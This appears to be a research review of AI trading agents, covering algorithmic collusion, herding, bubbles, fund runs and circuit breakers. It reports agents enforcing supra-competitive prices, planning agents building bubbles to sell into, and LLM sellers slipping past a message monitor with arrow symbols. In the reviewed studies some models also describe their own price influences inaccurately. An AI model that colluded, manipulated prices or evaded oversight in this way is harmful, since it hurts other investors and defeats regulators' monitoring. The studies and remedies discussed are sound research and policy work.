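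Nobody explained punishment to these agents, and their Q-tables contain no model of a rival. Dou and colleagues give a step-by-step account of how the strategy could arise:

1. Early in training, both agents choose orders at random. Against a random rival, large orders do better on average, so the agents come to favour them whatever the last price was.
2. As exploration fades, both agents place large orders. These push the price far from its usual level, and the agents learn that profits are low after such a price.
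3. After a moderate price, a large order now looks worse, because it leads to the low profits that follow an extreme price. Its Q-value sinks below that of a small order, and both agents switch to small orders.
4. Small orders keep the price moderate and profits high, which reinforces the switch. Large orders remain the best choice after an extreme price.

If one agent stops colluding, the market moves into a state where both agents compete. The agents' strategies therefore work like a threat, although each agent has only learned which order is most profitable after each price.

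This mechanism works only if the price reveals what the rival did, so it fails when noise traders dominate the price. It also fails when there are few information-insensitive investors, even if noise trading is light. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the order flow, so informed traders must keep their orders small relative to the noise to avoid revealing what they know. These orders are too hard to detect for either agent to notice and punish the other's deviations. Kyle's original market has no information-insensitive investors, so the theory predicts no punishment there.

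### Much noise: over-pruning

The agents in noisy markets earned collusive profits without punishing one another. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning, in which an agent abandons aggressive orders because bad luck has made those orders look unprofitable.

The two-trader example shows how this happens. Suppose the rival always orders 530 shares, and the agent has correctly learned that an order of 795 earns $298 on average and an order of 530 earns $265. It places the larger order. By chance, the noise traders buy 2,000 shares in the same period and push the price up by another 94 cents, so the agent loses about $450. If it uses a learning rate α of 0.1 and ignores later periods, its new estimate for the larger order is

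298 + 0.1 × (−450 − 298) ≈ $223

The smaller order now looks better, so the agent switches to it. Its estimate for the larger order stays at $223 unless it happens to explore that order again. Good luck affects the estimate only temporarily. If the noise traders had sold 2,000 shares, the estimate would have risen to about $373, but the agent would have kept placing the larger order, and later results would have brought the estimate back down.

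This asymmetry penalizes large orders more because their profits vary more. One standard deviation of noise changes the profit on 530 shares by $250 and the profit on 795 shares by $375. Both agents therefore drift towards small orders, as if they disliked risk, and end up trading much as a cartel would.

Several results support this explanation. In the noisy market, an agent forced to trade more aggressively earned more, and its rival did not react. Changing how much the agents valued future profits had little effect there but a large effect in the quiet market. A higher learning rate, which gives each chance result more weight, raised the agents' profits, and a rate very close to zero removed most of the collusion.

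An agent with a lower learning rate than its rival could exploit the rival's cautious trading. But when both agents had very low rates, both earned less. In an extension where the agents also learned which rate to use, they settled on high rates. Dou and colleagues argue that traders may therefore converge on crude algorithms. The argument is less convincing for real firms, which choose their own software and have a reason to upgrade it if that raises profits.

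A further reason for caution is that the agents needed 20 million periods, which would take more than three years if each period lasted one second of the US trading day. A firm would train its agent in a simulator first, usually without access to its competitors' agents. The collusion persisted despite large differences in learning rates, but both agents were still Q-learners that had trained together. Dou and colleagues describe the study as a qualitative proof of concept.

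### Collusion without an agreement

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", which by his count appears in some form 322 times in the Wharton paper's 44 pages. He wrote that to collude is to have a secret agreement, yet the paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent", and he asked how there can be wrongdoing without intent.

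Dou and colleagues define collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would by competing, and each could gain in the short run by deviating, at the others' expense. This definition doesn't require an agreement, so part of the dispute is about what "collusion" means. It also doesn't settle whether competition law covers such behaviour.

Brown's objection is stronger against over-pruning than against punishment of deviations. Agents that punish deviations serve the same function as a cartel agreement, whatever one calls it. Over-pruning agents share a mistake, and neither holds back for fear of the other. Either could immediately raise its profit by trading more aggressively. Other investors still lose from the reduced competition, but the reduction could end as soon as one firm fixed its software.

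### Forcing an agent to cheat

Tran and Yu (October 2026) use "collusion" only for outcomes that somebody enforces. High profits alone can't show enforcement, so they test how agents respond when one cheats. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and all future random numbers. In the copy, they force one agent to deviate for one period, then let both markets continue and compare them. If the rival behaves differently in the copy, the deviation is the cause.

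Tran and Yu apply the test to the Kyle market and to a pricing game in which two firms sell similar products. Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and the forced deviation lowers one firm's price to 1.63. If the rival also charges 1.63 in the next period, the rival's response is 1, a full match. In this game, a firm that cares only about its current profit will still match between 0.29 and 0.44 of a price cut. Tran and Yu call a response enforcement if it exceeds this benchmark and makes the deviation unprofitable. In the Kyle market, the benchmark is zero.

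They also change the scale of the market. If noise trading doubles, both competitive traders and a real cartel should double their orders, which leaves the index unchanged. A trader with a fixed habit doesn't adjust. For example, two agents that always order one unit per unit of value look fiercely competitive in the original market but like an overcautious cartel once noise trading doubles.

As a check, the researchers told some language models to punish deviations, and the test detected the punishment. It also detected punishment by Q-learning agents in the pricing game. These agents answered a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money.

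Q-learning traders in the Kyle market closed 86% of the gap between competition and the cartel, but when one was forced to deviate, its rivals didn't react at all and the deviation was profitable. An agent that ignored future profits, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even less. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated the agents' estimates for all the orders they could have placed, instead of only the order they did place. This confirms over-pruning, but it doesn't refute Dou and colleagues' account of punishment, because their theory also predicts no punishment in a market of this kind. With a tenth of the noise, rivals did respond weakly, but deviating was still profitable.

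Punishment has since appeared in another kind of trading. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) studied two agents that each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps at the lowest cost. Each agent's sales push the price down, so each has a reason to sell before the other. Their combined cost is lowest when each sells ten units in every step. The agents used neural networks and could see past prices and their own past trades, but not each other's trades. In all ten training runs, their costs were lower than under competition but higher than if both had sold evenly.

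The researchers then forced one agent to make the first trade of a schedule that would have been profitable against a passive rival. The rival responded by selling more in steps two to five, while the deviating agent still had most of its units left. In all 10,000 test cases, the deviating agent lost more from this response than it gained by deviating. Punishing the deviation cost the rival almost nothing on average, although other schedules would have earned it more and hurt the deviating agent less.

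This is the clearest evidence so far that neural-network trading agents can learn to enforce restraint, but it comes from an extremely quiet market. The researchers set random price movements to almost zero, so any unexpected price change revealed the other agent's trade. The punishment was also tiny, at most around a tenth of a unit per step. Koulouris and Campajola say future work should test stronger noise, more agents and other deviations.

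None of these experiments involved a live market. The best-known field evidence on algorithmic collusion comes from a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Petrol stations can see each other's prices directly, whereas traders have to infer a rival's orders from a noisy price.

### What small language models learned from their rivals

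Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million parameters. In the trading market, each model trained against copies of itself. Some learned to order exactly the value shown in their prompt. When the noise volume was twice its basic level, this strategy happened to earn as much as a cartel would, about 1.15 times the competitive profit. But the agents did not react to deviations, and they placed the same orders when no rival was present.

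Results varied more in the pricing game because the researchers varied the rival that agents trained against. The "tit-for-tat" rival copied the agent's last price. The "cheater" rival undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of the periods, unless the agent deterred it with a costly price war. After training, each agent played against a copy of itself.

| Training rival | What the agent learned | Profit of two copies, relative to competition | Response to a 10% price cut | Does the cut pay? |
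|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Its own copies | Charge cost plus a fixed amount | about 1 | 0 | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit-for-tat | Charge twice the cost | 1.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Cheater | Charge twice the cost, but copy the rival's price | 1.49 | 1 | No in 4 of 9 training runs |

The agents trained against tit-for-tat and the cheater earned almost identical profits from opposite strategies. The agent trained against tit-for-tat learned never to undercut because its opponent matched every cut. It never faced an unprovoked cut, so it didn't learn to respond to one. The agent trained against the cheater learned to match cuts. When two agents trained against the cheater met, they enforced high prices, though neither had been trained to defend them. A regulator looking only at prices and profits could not have told the two strategies apart.

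The enforcement was weak. In the runs shown, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. The agents never learned the price war that would have deterred the cheater and earned them more. In each run, the agent tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When the researchers forced price wars into a tenth of the responses, the agents learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

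Q-learning agents that tried every price discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount of experience as the language models, they discovered it in one of 50 runs. So what an agent learns about collusion depends on what it tries during training as well as on the reward. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find strategies that these agents missed.

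### What prompted models did

Most firms that build a trading agent on a language model will prompt an existing model instead of training one. Tran and Yu tested 13 models this way, with prompts that mentioned neither competition nor collusion. The traders earned the competitive profit or less. In 24 tests where traders could see each other's orders, they never punished a deviation to a statistically significant degree. GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive level, while models that didn't reason before answering often placed similar orders regardless of how much noise there was.

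In the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched a 10% cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models charged high prices for a less strategic reason, seemingly because they tended to choose particular numbers whatever the currency unit. Multiplying the unit by ten moved the index for six of the seven combinations of model and setting tested with the researchers' own prompt.

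Communication makes coordination easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) created a market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. In a double auction, buyers post bids while sellers post offers, much as in an order book. Each lot of metal cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Each seller could sell one lot per round for 30 rounds. In some sessions, the sellers could message each other, received a warning that a regulator was monitoring them, or received a message from their chief executive demanding healthy margins.

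| Conditions for the sellers (GPT-4.1) | Average sale price | Total profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could message each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they made fewer sales and probably less profit. The uncertainty ranges for profit are wide and overlap. The experiment had ten sessions with messages and ten without, and it used GPT-4.1, which was already an old model by late 2026.

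The oversight system read the sellers' messages and, when it found strong signs of collusion, limited all further messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent symbols such as a downward arrow, which could still signal a price move. Oversight lowered prices when it was the only pressure on the sellers, but had almost no effect once the chief executive had written to them.

According to that message, management scored agents on the average price of their completed trades and would decommission those with poor margins. This was in effect a misspecified objective, because a seller can raise its average price by refusing most sales. Some of the high prices may therefore reflect stubbornness rather than collusion, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. They measured coordination by having another language model grade the sellers' reasoning, and did not test whether sellers would punish one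 who undercut the rest.

### Can an agent's reasoning give it away?

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so a supervisor could try to catch collusion by reading it. Lee and Park (2026) tested this idea in *Faithful yet Collusive* with nine models playing 300-round pricing games. They compared the influences each model mentioned with those that statistical tests found in its prices. They also checked whether each model's stated intent, competitive or cooperative, matched its pricing.

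Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profits, with an index of 0.98 when two firms competed and 0.36 when three did. It openly stated its intent to cooperate but inaccurately described what influenced its prices. GPT-5 described the influences on its own prices more accurately than any other model did, but still kept prices above the competitive level, with indices of 0.56 and 0.27. Across the models, accurate reasoning had no clear relationship to competitive behaviour.

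Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. Their subtitle's claim that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion is too strong, because a supervisor who read Sonnet's reasoning would have found the cooperative intent. The study measured profits rather than enforcement, so it can't show which high prices depended on a threat of punishment.

Written threats can also mislead, because agents don't always carry them out. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and some open models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, about four fifths of the messages proposed acting together, but none of the traders responded to a deviation.

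### Which remedy fits which mechanism

Agents can punish a rival for deviating only if they detect the deviation, so one remedy is to make detection harder. Removing the previous price from the agents' information worked in Dou and colleagues' simulation, but real prices are public, and a firm that profits from collusion has little reason to withhold them from its own agent. Making prices noisier could backfire, because over-pruning replaces punishment as the source of collusion when noise is high. Adding competitors also helps, since the profit index in the low-noise simulations fell as the number of agents rose beyond four.

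Developers can also train agents not to retaliate. Koulouris and Campajola describe CURB, a method that penalises an agent for changing its behaviour in response to past events and adds artificial examples of deviations that go unpunished. It reduced collusion and weakened retaliation in games where firms set prices or quantities. In trading, such a penalty might also discourage legitimate responses to past prices.

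To reduce over-pruning, a developer can lower the learning rate, have the agent retry orders it has abandoned, or estimate after each period what the other possible orders would have earned. That estimate requires a model of price impact, and an error in the model would create a new bias. Firms have an incentive to try these fixes, since an agent that learns accurately can profit when its rivals trade too cautiously. A rule against retaliation wouldn't help, because the agents don't retaliate.

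Developers need to test agents with fixed habits in markets of different sizes, with different currencies and without rivals. The choice of training opponents also matters. A developer might reasonably train an agent against an aggressive undercutter to make it robust, but end up with one that enforces high prices when it trades against copies of itself. The risk would be greater if many firms bought the same agent. Aldridge notes that agents running the same model may also make the same errors, which could cause problems even in a market that handles independent errors well.

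For language-model agents that communicate, the evidence favours removing private channels between competitors over monitoring their messages. Owners should also avoid goals such as a high average price, which agents in the auction experiment pursued despite warnings about oversight.

Before an agent is deployed, a firm or regulator can run Tran and Yu's test to find out which remedy is needed. The test requires a market and agents that can be copied, and an agent that punishes only repeated or very large deviations could pass it. The agent's written reasoning is useful for deciding what to test, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks it as the weakest form of evidence, below order logs and exchange records. Those logs and records are more reliable about what the agent did, but if no rival has ever deviated, they can't show how the agent would respond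 to a deviation.

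## What happens when many agents trade in the same market?

Trading agents that neither manipulate prices nor collude can still cause a crash by all selling at once. This is an example of herding, in which many traders, human or automated, make the same trade at the same time because they copy each other or reason alike. A firm can't find the problem by testing its own agent alone, because the damage depends on what everyone else's agents do.

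### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose ten agents hold equal numbers of a share that trades at $100. Each has a loss limit, a price at which it must sell its whole holding, and each of these sales lowers the price by $1. A crash could develop like this:

1. All the agents receive the same bad news, and the price drops to $95.
2. Agents whose limits are at or above $95 sell.
3. Their sales push the price down to other agents' limits, so those agents sell too.
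4. Market makers end up with a growing stock of shares that are losing value. They bid less, bid for fewer shares or withdraw, and each further sale moves the price more.

The outcome depends on how much the limits differ.

| | Limits spread from $96 down to $78 | All ten limits at $95 |
|---|---|---|
| News lowers the price to $96 | One agent sells, price ends at $95 | Nobody sells, price stays at $96 |
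| News lowers the price to $95 | Two agents sell, price ends at $93 | Ten agents sell, price ends at $85 |
| The same, but each sale after the fifth costs $2 | Two agents sell, price ends at $93 | Ten agents sell, price ends at $80 |

Identical limits make this market calmer after mild news but much more volatile after slightly stronger news. A regulator who compared the two markets over a quiet year would probably prefer the one with identical limits, even though it is more dangerous.

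Borrowing has a similar effect even without loss limits. A fund with $500 million of shares and $100 million of its own capital loses $5 million when prices fall by 1%. To get back to five dollars of shares per dollar of capital, it must sell another $20 million. If forced sales of this kind lower the price by a further b% for every 1% it falls, then

total fall = initial fall / (1 − b)

The fall doubles if b is 0.5 and is five times as large if b is 0.8. If b reaches 1, prices keep falling until the forced sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive.

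This can also happen without artificial intelligence. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and follow similar strategies. Information from market participants suggested that hedge funds had contributed to a rise in French bond yields, and so a fall in bond prices, by cutting positions funded with borrowed money. The effect on other markets was limited, and trading in UK government bonds continued to work well.

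### Same model, same data, same limits

The danger from many agents depends on how closely their orders are correlated. If n agents place orders with standard deviation s, and any two orders have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the combined order is

s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With s at 1,000 shares, this gives:

| Correlation between agents | 100 agents | 200 agents |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10,000 shares | 14,100 shares |
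| 0.3 | 55,400 shares | 110,200 shares |
| 1 | 100,000 shares | 200,000 shares |

Agents' orders largely cancel out when they are independent, but not when they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number of agents almost doubles their combined order and so roughly quadruples its variance. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) similarly presents a model in which correlated signals make systemic risk grow faster than the use of AI.

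Agents' trades can be correlated because the agents share a model, data or risk limits. If a news agency reports that a bank "will not make its scheduled payment early", agents built on the same language model may all misread this as a missed payment. If the agency reports a missed payment by mistake, even agents built on different models will make the same error, because they share the data. Agents that never read the news will still sell together if the price falls to a loss limit they share.

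The remedy depends on the cause. Using models from several suppliers makes agents less likely to misread information in the same way, but it doesn't help when a report is false or when everyone copied their loss limits from the same rulebook.

The data that agents share can include their training data. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained reinforcement-learning agents in a simulated stock market, some with experience of a price bubble and some without. Inexperienced agents followed short-term trends and made bubbles larger. Agents that had been through a bubble traded on the share's underlying value, which tended to suppress bubbles and sometimes prevented them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this could produce a cycle, with bubbles returning as the memory of the last one fades. If many firms train their agents on the same decade without a bubble, all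 of those agents could lack that experience when the next one starts.

### Leaving a mutual fund

A mutual fund may promise investors their money at short notice while holding assets that are slow to sell. When many investors withdraw, the fund has to sell at a discount, and those who stay bear the loss. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of AI investor in this situation.

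Their fund has 50 investors with one share each, of whom 30 can choose between taking $1 now and staying. Raising $1 costs the fund $1.25 of assets. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. When θ is 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves, $1.00 if 20 investors leave and only $0.79 if 29 leave. It is therefore sensible to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave. Below 0.5, leaving is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is.

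One group of investors consisted of Q-learning agents that trained together for 500,000 rounds. The other used R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a separate call to the model for each investor and no training in the game. Both groups behaved as theory predicts at the extremes of θ. In between, the Q-learners all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above, while some of the language-model investors left and others stayed.

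Their written reasoning explains why. Some agents expected the rest to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Others assumed the two choices were equally likely, or prepared for the worst. All had received the same prompt, and Anand and colleagues had set the model's randomness to zero, so tiny numerical differences between calls were apparently enough to make their reasoning diverge.

The researchers then added a risk of default. Investors who stayed now got the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The language-model investors calculated the average and behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learners all left for most values of θ and began to stay only at around 0.85. At 0.8, staying is worth $1.60 on average if nobody leaves and $1.05 if all the others do, so the Q-learners gave up money by leaving.

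The cause is closely related to over-pruning, which made Q-learning traders give up aggressive orders after bad luck. Suppose an investor correctly values staying at $1.60 and has a learning rate of 0.1. Each default cuts that estimate by 10%, so five in a row reduce it to $0.94, and leaving, which always pays $1, now looks better. The chance that any given five rounds are all defaults is only 1 in 3,125, but such streaks do happen over long training. Departures also lower the payoff for those who stay.

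The traders' caution raised their profits at other investors' expense, but here caution hurts the agents and drains the fund. Making defaults less severe reduced the problem. When investors got 75 cents after a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, the Q-learners started staying in the fund at a value of θ about 0.2 lower. A slower learning rate only delayed the mass withdrawals.

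Another version gave each investor a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. The Q-learners still left too often, but they no longer all left together. The language-model investors became more predictable, because they all reasoned that they should leave if their own estimate was below a certain threshold. In one run with θ at 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, all using this reasoning.

Sharing a model did not guarantee that language-model investors would act alike, though sharing exact data helped the Q-learners do so. In an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), one of the researchers called language models the safer choice for financial stability but the less predictable one. That advice is based on one language model, which happened to be good at calculating averages, with three runs per setting in a game without market prices. When Anand and colleagues removed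 all mention of funds and money from the prompt, fewer of the language-model investors left, so the wording of the task also affects how fragile the fund is.

### A bubble built to be sold

The agents in the fund harmed themselves by accident, but in newer work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, agents create instability because it is profitable. The researchers' earlier Q-learning traders reacted to past prices, while the new ones also plan by anticipating how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities.

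*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators and many "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The market also has arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited money.

Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.50, and only the speculators know. Together they buy 10,000 shares at an average of $10.40, and they keep buying after the price has passed $10.50. The rise attracts trend-followers, who push the price higher. The speculators sell them the 10,000 shares at an average of $10.90, and the price then falls back to $10.50. The speculators make $5,000, the trend-followers lose $4,000, and the original sellers miss out on the other $1,000.

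Dou gives two reasons why such a plan should be hard to coordinate. Once the price is far above the share's value, each speculator wants to sell before the others, so a plan to sell together tends to break down. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who deviated from the plan.

The agents overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learned a layered version of the price-trigger strategy seen in the collusion experiments. When trend-following was strong, they settled on creating bubbles and then selling into them. They also did the reverse, pushing prices too low and buying back. Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the strategy makes prices more volatile, but he doesn't give the size of the effect. The strategy resembles that of Flo, Hall's hypothetical agent that profits by making prices more wrong.

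Goldstein considers such experiments quite credible as a guide to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This answers only part of the usual objection to experiments. The agents may behave as they would in a real market, but the researchers chose how their victims behave, as in the spoofing simulations. Those simulations are best read as showing that planning agents can discover spoofing where enough predictable trend-followers exist.

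Those trend-followers can also be AI agents. The inexperienced agents that Zhu and colleagues trained followed trends, and so did many language models in another experiment.

### Bubbles among language models

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, adapted a classic experiment in which people trade a share whose value they could work out. In each market, 20 copies of one language model traded with each other for 20 periods. Every agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash, and cash earned 5% per period. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal chances, and the researchers bought back all shares for 14 at the end. The value of a share is therefore always

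0.7 / 0.05 = 14

The prompt gave the agents this number and told them to maximise their final wealth. On average across the 14 models tested, the price nevertheless rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back.

Pricing errors differed greatly between models. The table shows typical errors in units of price, converted from the reported squared errors. In the mixed markets, 12 agents used one model and 12 used another.

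| Model | Error with only this model | Error in mixed markets |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |

Llama 3.3 priced the share almost perfectly, while the previous version produced one of the largest bubbles. If firms all upgraded their models at once, they could suddenly change how a market behaves, for better or worse.

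Mixing models helped in some markets but not others. The experiment's ban on short selling may have contributed to this. An agent that recognises a bubble can sell its four shares, but can then do nothing more to bring the price down.

The agents extrapolated from recent prices. An extra 10% rise in the latest period lifted their forecast for the next ten periods by about four percentage points, although they knew the share's value was constant. Another language model scored their written plans for 20 patterns of reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. When the price was above 14, scores were higher than at other times by 0.20 for knowingly riding a bubble, 0.18 for chasing momentum and only 0.01 for imitating others. These agents seem to have herded mainly because they reasoned alike.

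Ouyang and Sui also changed the prompts of all the agents in a market to encourage or discourage one pattern of reasoning at a time. The figures below are probably average prices. Ouyang and Sui don't label the unit, and their text treats the figures as scores for the patterns, but those scores can't exceed 1. With unchanged prompts, the figure was 16.96.

| Pattern of reasoning | Encouraged | Discouraged |
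|---|---:|---:|
| Ride the bubble and resell | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Follow momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Believe in a "new era" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Extrapolate past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Imitate others | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Avoid losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Encouraging momentum-chasing enlarged the bubble, and discouraging it removed about half of the overpricing. The instruction about imitation made no clear difference. Encouraging loss aversion, which is considered a bias in people, almost eliminated the bubble. Nine of the 20 prompts that discouraged a behavior reduced overpricing by a statistically significant amount.

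Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails" in the prompts of commercial trading agents. Such prompts worked in a market where every agent knew the correct price. Nobody knows it in a real market, where an instruction to trust one's own estimate of value helps only if the estimate is good. Because every agent would share the compulsory wording, a flaw in it might also lead them all to make the same mistake at once. The tested models were old by late 2026, so their ranking matters less than the finding that a few sentences in a prompt can change the size of a bubble.

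### Reasons to expect less herding

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee, found that language models herd less than people. Hansen and Lee had language models repeat a laboratory experiment that other researchers had run with human traders. The participants trade one after another, and each receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see the earlier trades. A participant herds by ignoring the hint and copying the earlier trades. The language models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than the people had.

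Hansen and Lee could still get the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit in situations where herding is profitable. Owners usually want profit, so this exception may matter more in practice than the main result. The experiment tests whether agents copy others. Because it gives each agent a different hint, it doesn't cover the danger that thousands of agents receive the same hint and interpret it in the same way.

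Other results are encouraging too. Six of Ouyang and Sui's 14 models kept prices within about 0.6 of the true value when they traded among themselves. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites evidence that machine learning can make share prices more informative, but mentions the concern that similar strategies will make markets fragile.

New agents could also make a market more diverse at first, because their mistakes differ from those of the traders already there. Suppose a share a of all trading comes from agents and the rest from people. Orders within each group have a correlation of ρ, but the two groups' orders are unrelated. In a large market, the variance of the combined order is then proportional to

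ρ × [a² + (1 − a)²]

This falls by half as the agents' share of trading rises from zero to 50%, and then climbs back to its starting point as agents replace the remaining people. So if early adoption seems to calm markets, that would not show that further adoption is safe. The benefit is smaller if agents and people make similar mistakes. Language models learn from human writing, and the ones in the bubble experiment extrapolated much as people do.

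### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. It applies to everyone, whatever caused the move. In the United States, falls in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close trigger halts across the whole stock market:

| Fall in the index | Halt |
|---:|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | Another 15 minutes |
| 20% | The rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. The thresholds were wider in 2010, and the Flash Crash did not reach them.

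Individual shares have their own limits. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes.

A halt interrupts the cycle of falling prices and forced sales. It gives people time to check whether news is true, find out what their agents are doing and bring in money to buy. But it doesn't remove the reasons to sell. In the example with ten identical loss limits, a halt triggered by a 7% fall would stop trading at $93, after two agents had sold. The other eight would still be past their limits when trading resumed. Unless buyers arrived or owners changed the limits during the halt, the price would keep falling to $85.

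Halts can also speed up selling before they start, because traders who fear being locked in try to get out first. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a full-day closure at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. A learning agent could learn to sell early without being told to if positions it still held when a halt began tended to lose money in training. Nobody appears to have tested this with current agents.

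Anand and colleagues favour circuit breakers because these work even if nobody knows which kind of AI caused the selling. They also want regulators to collect data on which types of AI market participants use and how they train them. In their experiments, one type of investor emptied a fund that was safe with another type.

### What a halt costs

A halt is expensive for anyone who needs to trade while it lasts. For example, a pension fund might plan to sell shares to raise $50 million in collateral due by the end of the day. If the stock market closes, the fund must borrow, miss the deadline or sell other assets, such as government bonds. If many funds sell bonds, the halt has moved the selling to the bond market. A bank that has sold options faces a similar problem, because it can no longer trade shares to limit its losses on those options.

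Pausing some securities while others keep trading causes further trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Some exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, fell well below the value of their holdings. Traders normally profit by closing such gaps, but that was hard when parts of the basket weren't trading.

The threshold for halting trading is a compromise. A low threshold stops a crash sooner but also interrupts trading on ordinary bad days, when the price is falling because the shares are worth less. On those days a halt only delays the correction and leaves everyone unsure of the price.

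### A kill switch for the whole market

*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech on 30 June by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, set out how AI agents could affect markets, payments and cyber security. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Regulators should therefore ask whether agents' behaviour can be observed and contained across the whole system, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

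Market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, Computer Weekly reports. Breeden described this as an option under consideration. Breeden also said in the speech, according to a report carried by Euronext, that trading firms now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, although that could change quickly.

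A market-wide switch that stops all trading would be a circuit breaker with a different trigger. Somebody would have to decide within minutes whether a model is faulty. They couldn't tell from prices alone, because agents that sell on correct bad news and agents that sell on a misreading produce the same fall.

If the switch stops only AI agents, exchanges need to know which orders come from them. Firms would have to label those orders, and regulators would have to define an agent, for which surveys already use different definitions. The switch would also stop any agents that were buying or making markets. In a market that depended on them, this could remove more buyers than sellers and make prices fall further.

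Brunnermeier (2026) recommends segmented markets that preserve a human fallback in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference. People would then still be able to trade if agents failed. The fallback would work only if people used it regularly, since market makers won't keep staff and capital ready for a market that operates only in emergencies. Splitting trade between markets also makes each less liquid on ordinary days.

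### What central banks are testing

In January 2026, British members of parliament accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. The Bank disagreed and said in a letter published in April that it was running scenario analyses and simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on herding.

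In November, Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Hall had seen none of these risks in the market in 2024. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, to which Hall and Breeden belong, examined in its November assessment what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. The Bank of England report adds that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. None of these warnings identifies a market crash that AI agents caused.

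Project Logos may provide some of the missing evidence. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is running it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents will manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will study how the agents interpret information, divide their money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way at its last update in June.

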